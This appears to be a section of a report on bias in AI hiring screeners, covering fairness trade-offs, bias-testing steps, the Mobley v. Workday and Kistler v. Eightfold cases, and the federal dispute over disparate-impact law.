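Most of these remedies aim to treat equally qualified people the same, which can conflict with selecting each group at the same rate. Suppose an employer has 100 interview places and requires a certificate. 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women hold the certificate.

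| Policy | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview everyone with the certificate | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Make the smallest change that passes the four-fifths rule | 55 | 45 | 0.82 |
| Interview men and women at the same rate | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

The first policy treats all certificate holders alike but fails the four-fifths rule. The equal-rate policy rejects ten men who have the certificate and interviews ten women who don't. No choice of 100 applicants can meet both aims, because men and women hold the certificate at different rates.

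The case for equal treatment is that each applicant deserves to be judged on their own qualifications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* argues that a screener fails this basic requirement if it systematically favours any group. The ten rejected men did not cause the difference in certificates.

The argument for equal rates is that the requirement may be unfair. If the certificate depends mainly on who could afford a course, treating all holders alike carries an earlier disadvantage into the next stage. A model trained on past hiring may also give weight to the certificate only because earlier recruiters did.

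The stronger argument depends largely on whether the certificate predicts good work. If it does, as with a nursing licence, interviewing people without it helps nobody, and the employer would do better to recruit more widely. If it predicts little, the employer can replace it, for example with a practical test. A test that 50 men and 48 women pass would allow equal treatment and give an impact ratio of 0.96. An employer should therefore examine its requirements before it adjusts anyone's score.

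### Checks before and after deployment

The following sequence puts the least expensive checks first. It uses hiring as the example, but a lender or insurer could follow the same steps.

Before deployment:

1. Write down what the job requires, which groups to compare and how large a gap would stop the launch. Deciding this first prevents the company from excusing an inconvenient result.
2. Remove names and other details that the job does not require. Store information about applicants' groups separately, so that the model cannot use it but the company can test for bias. Check whether the model refuses any of the edited applications.
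3. Run paired tests on the complete product, with its real instructions, company documents, reasoning settings and cut-off. Include borderline applicants, and vary dialect, career gaps and combinations of characteristics as well as names.
4. Submit identical applications several times. If 4% of decisions change without any edit and 5% change with a new name, most of the changes are ordinary instability. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) uses repeated runs as a baseline in this way.
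5. Check that the test works. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several question formats, planting a gap of known size, and confirming that every group has applications of the same quality.
6. Measure accuracy on applications that qualified people have already assessed. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* uses a separate set of labelled résumés for this, since a model that rejects everyone would show no gap between groups.
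7. If the gap is too large, apply one remedy at a time and repeat the tests. Look for a gap in the opposite direction, lower accuracy and a change in the number of people accepted.

After deployment:

1. Compare selection rates by group at each stage, along with refusals and errors. A difference is a reason to examine the requirements and repeat the paired tests, not proof that the model caused it.
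2. Have staff assess a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, before they see the model's recommendations.
3. Repeat the paired and accuracy tests whenever the vendor changes the model, or anyone changes the instructions, documents or cut-off. Ask the vendor to announce changes in advance, and run a small set of fixed applications regularly in case it does not.
4. If a gap exceeds the limit, stop using the recommendations, find the applications they affected and have people reassess them without the scores.

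## How the law assigns responsibility

Under American law, an employer that rejects people based on a biased model's output is still responsible for the decision. Its software vendor may be liable too, according to early rulings in *Mobley v. Workday*, though the court has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. It is less clear whether the company that developed the underlying model is liable. The federal government is trying to narrow disparate impact, the legal theory behind most of the claims against Workday.

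### The employer, the vendor and the model developer

If the nurse with the two-year career gap sues over the lost interview, the obvious defendant is the hospital. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal laws prohibit discrimination based on disability or against people aged 40 or over.

Buying the software from another company does not remove this responsibility. Duane Morris's *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* describes the court's reasoning in July 2024. The law covers employers' agents as well as employers, so an employer cannot escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring. An agent that takes on such a function can also be liable.

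The nurse might therefore have a claim against the software's vendor if the hospital relied on the software to decide whom to reject. The claim would be weaker if the software only applied a rule the hospital had written, such as excluding anyone without a nursing licence. In Mobley's case, the judge relied on the allegation that Workday's software did more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way".

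Before that ruling, the court asked the parties about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. The employers might not know about the filter, and the vendor is not the applicants' employer. If vendors could never be liable as agents, perhaps nobody would be liable for the deliberate discrimination.

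This reasoning fits a model developer less well. The hospital has not delegated hiring to the developer, which may not know that its model is being used to assess nurses. A developer that sold its own recruitment product would be in much the same position as Workday. Mobley's claims do not settle either question, because they are against the vendor of the recruitment software.

### What the court has decided in Mobley v. Workday

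Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. The table lists the main rulings, mostly as recorded in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

| Date | Ruling |
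|---|---|
| January 2024 | Dismissed the first complaint but allowed Mobley to amend it |
| July 2024 | Dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the theory that Workday is an employment agency, but allowed disparate-impact claims against it as an agent |
| May 2025 | Allowed applicants aged 40 or over to receive notice of the age claim and join it |
| July 2025 | Included applicants scored, ranked or screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired |
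| May 2026 | Refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data |
| 22 June 2026 | Allowed claims under California law and a disability claim based on proxies |
| 6 July 2026 | Refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law |

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications. She cited the number of rejections, their timing (some came within an hour of his application or outside business hours) and his allegation that Workday's systems relied on biased training data.

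Plausibility is a low standard. An applicant with a 5% chance of success each time has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of 100 straight rejections, if the results are independent. With a 1% chance of success, the figure is about 37%. Even a very unlikely run of rejections would not show whether the cause was race, age, disability or something else. To prove disparate impact, Mobley needs evidence about how the software treated whole groups.

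The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday objected that it does not recommend or screen out applicants, and that employers and applicants differed too much for a joint case. The judge answered that all the applicants challenged the same alleged policy, the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen them. Workday can ask her to break up the group once both sides have gathered more evidence.

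The group could be very large. According to court filings cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's software. That figure counts applications rather than people, and it does not show how many were rejected because of an AI score.

The June 2026 decision extended the case in two ways. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that California's employment discrimination law can apply to applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state. Under that law, Workday would be liable for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not its customers were also liable.

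The judge also allowed another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, to argue that the software inferred poor health from details such as medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. Hughes alleges discrimination because of asthma and past cancer, according to HR Dive. Her claim resembles the career-gap problem in tests of language models, though she still has to prove that the software used such details. The judge dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

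Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false. It said that its customers keep full control of hiring, that its technology uses only job qualifications, and that it tests its products rigorously to confirm they do not harm protected groups.

The plaintiffs cannot check those tests. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, the court found that attorney-client privilege protects the test data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Publicly mentioning that the tests existed did not waive the privilege.

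The court also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data because it found that Workday did not control the data. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. The court did give the plaintiffs access to the reports Workday had filed with the government on the make-up of its own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools itself. Future claimants may not have such reports, because the EEOC has voted to stop requiring them.

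### Whether Workday's tools are language models

The rulings are better evidence about the law than about language models. The May 2025 order describes Candidate Skills Match, one of the tools at issue, as AI that extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and reports a result such as "strong" or "low". Either a language model or older software could do this.

Mobley also alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics, whose models were not language models. He alleges that another tool learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them. That bias would come from the employer's past decisions rather than from web text. Workday says the second tool only connects customers to other companies' AI.

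Mobley's applications began in 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release, so large language models are unlikely to explain the earliest rejections. But the agency theory does not depend on the technology, so if it succeeds, it could also apply to a vendor whose product sends résumés to a language model.

### Kistler v. Eightfold and credit-reporting law

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California court in January 2026, do not have to prove discrimination. Their claims rest on the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), they compare Eightfold, the maker of Match Score, to a company that compiles credit reports. They allege that its platform collects information from sources such as social media profiles and scores applicants' likelihood of success without telling them or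 letting them challenge the result.

These are also allegations, and the court had not decided by October 2026 whether the credit-reporting laws apply. If they do, applicants could gain rights to notice and correction whether or not the scores are biased. Rejected applicants would at least learn from the notice that software had assessed them.

Correcting an applicant's data would do less to reduce bias itself. An applicant could remove a job that belongs to somebody with the same name, but the model could still mark the applicant down for a two-year career gap that is recorded accurately.

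### The dispute over disparate impact

Disparate impact entered American employment law through *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black people, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that such requirements could be unlawful even without discriminatory intent. Congress added the doctrine to Title VII in 1991, and a claim now has three steps:

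1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparity.

In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal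 money.

The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The memo concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination, and would make each step harder for applicants. They would need strong proof that a specific practice caused the disparity. Employers would only have to show that the practice was a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Applicants would then have to prove that an alternative worked just as well, taking its cost into account.

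These changes could decide a case against the hospital whose screening software rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year, and therefore more women than men. The EEOC's approach would require evidence that the rule is necessary for the job, while the memo's might require only a plausible reason, such as that recent practice keeps a nurse's skills current. A practical test might be fairer, but the hospital could object that it costs more.

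The first step can also be difficult with a language model, because there may be no written rule about career gaps to challenge. In *Mobley*, the court accepted the use of algorithmic screening as a specific practice. If another court required applicants to identify what inside the model caused the disparity, few could do so without the vendor's data.

The memo's central argument is that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

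In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the memo mischaracterises how the standard of proof works and misreads the law's text and purpose.

The memo has some support in earlier decisions. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity could raise serious constitutional questions. But the three-step test already lets an employer justify a disparity, so a disparity alone does not make the employer liable. The memo's focus on intent is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was a serious risk of discriminatory intent in that case, since the employer, Duke Power, had segregated its jobs by race and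 introduced its test on the day Title VII took effect.

Crowell & Moring point out that the memo does not have the force of law, though employers will probably use its arguments in court. It also leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place, as the National Law Review notes in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Even if the EEOC rescinds its guidelines containing the four-fifths rule, as it plans to, the disparate-impact provisions that Congress added in 1991 will remain.

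Several states have said they will continue to enforce the doctrine. On 17 September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including California, New York, Illinois and Washington, called the doctrine longstanding and constitutional in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argued that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. Their guidance also covers housing and loans, while the June memo interprets only the federal law on employment.

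### What applicants can claim without it

Even if courts accepted the memo's reading of Title VII, applicants would have other claims. The table shows what each would require.

| Claim | What the applicant would have to show | Main difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Worse treatment because of a protected attribute | Connecting the model's preference to the employer's intent |
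| Disability discrimination | For a "screen out" claim, that the disability lowered the score and cost them an opportunity | Learning which details affected the score |
| Disparate impact under state law | An unjustified disparity, in a state that recognises the claim | Obtaining selection rates by group |
| Credit reporting, if *Kistler* succeeds | A report compiled without the required notice or chance to correct it | Establishing that the law covers the vendor's score |

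Disparate treatment is the most direct claim when a model reacts to names. A paired test can provide strong evidence that the name caused the decision, but it is weaker evidence of intent, because the employer may not have known about the model's preference. In 2024, the court dismissed Mobley's intentional-discrimination claims but allowed his claims about the software's effects.

If a hospital's own test shows that its software marks down Black applicants' names and the hospital keeps using it, an applicant could argue that the hospital has chosen to discriminate. Statistics can also support this argument, because the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that unequal results can be evidence of a discriminatory motive, even though it objects to liability based on those results alone.

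Age claims are less certain. The memo does not cover the federal age law, but Workday disputes that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under that law. The July 2026 ruling prevented an immediate appeal but did not rule out a later one.

### Rules on bias tests and notice

Lawsuits usually begin after someone has lost an opportunity, but rules on testing and notice apply earlier. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless the tools have had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish the audit results and give candidates ten business days' notice before using the tools.

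Mills reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing misdirected complaints and superficial reviews. The city began proactive investigations in January 2026 and has since issued its first substantial fines. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

Published audits give applicants information that Workday's privileged tests do not. But an audit of overall results can miss bias in particular jobs, as one would have with pymetrics.

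Other state measures deal with decisions about existing workers. In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 947, which would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline people. It would require independent verification of such decisions and a notice telling workers what data the system used. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature at the end of September and, if signed, would take effect in July 2027. Mills also describes a Connecticut rule that requires employers, from October 2026, to disclose whether AI contributed to a mass layoff.

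Neither measure requires a comparison between groups. An employer could disclose its use of AI, have a manager verify each dismissal, and still not know whether the system recommended dismissing older workers more often than younger ones. The EU AI Act, by contrast, includes possible bias in its data requirements for high-risk systems.

### When a model favours a disadvantaged group

Title VII protects men and white applicants as well as women and Black applicants. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected an extra burden that some lower courts had placed on claimants from majority groups. This matters because several newer language models have favoured women or Black applicants in tests.

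A man who lost an interview because of such a preference could therefore claim disparate treatment. Like other applicants, he would have difficulty proving the employer's intent. If he claimed disparate impact instead, the June memo's stricter requirements would apply to him too.

An employer could not easily defend the preference as a way to increase diversity. Title VII does not allow business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel also cites a 2026 appeals court ruling that a diversity preference is not a legitimate reason for an employment decision. The EEOC has rescinded decades-old guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*.

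This affects which remedies for bias an employer can safely use. Hiding everyone's name carries little risk because it treats all applicants alike. Adding points to one group's scores, or giving it a lower cut-off, treats people differently because of a protected attribute. In the certificate example, the equal-rate policy would be hard to defend.

The law is less clear about retraining a biased model. New Haven discarded the results of people who had already taken an exam, whereas a vendor that corrects its model before using it has not taken an opportunity from any particular applicant. But the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral measure is discriminatory if its purpose is to change the racial balance. A company would probably have a stronger defence if it retrained the model to give identical applications the same score, and could show this with paired tests, than if it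 aimed for a particular selection rate.
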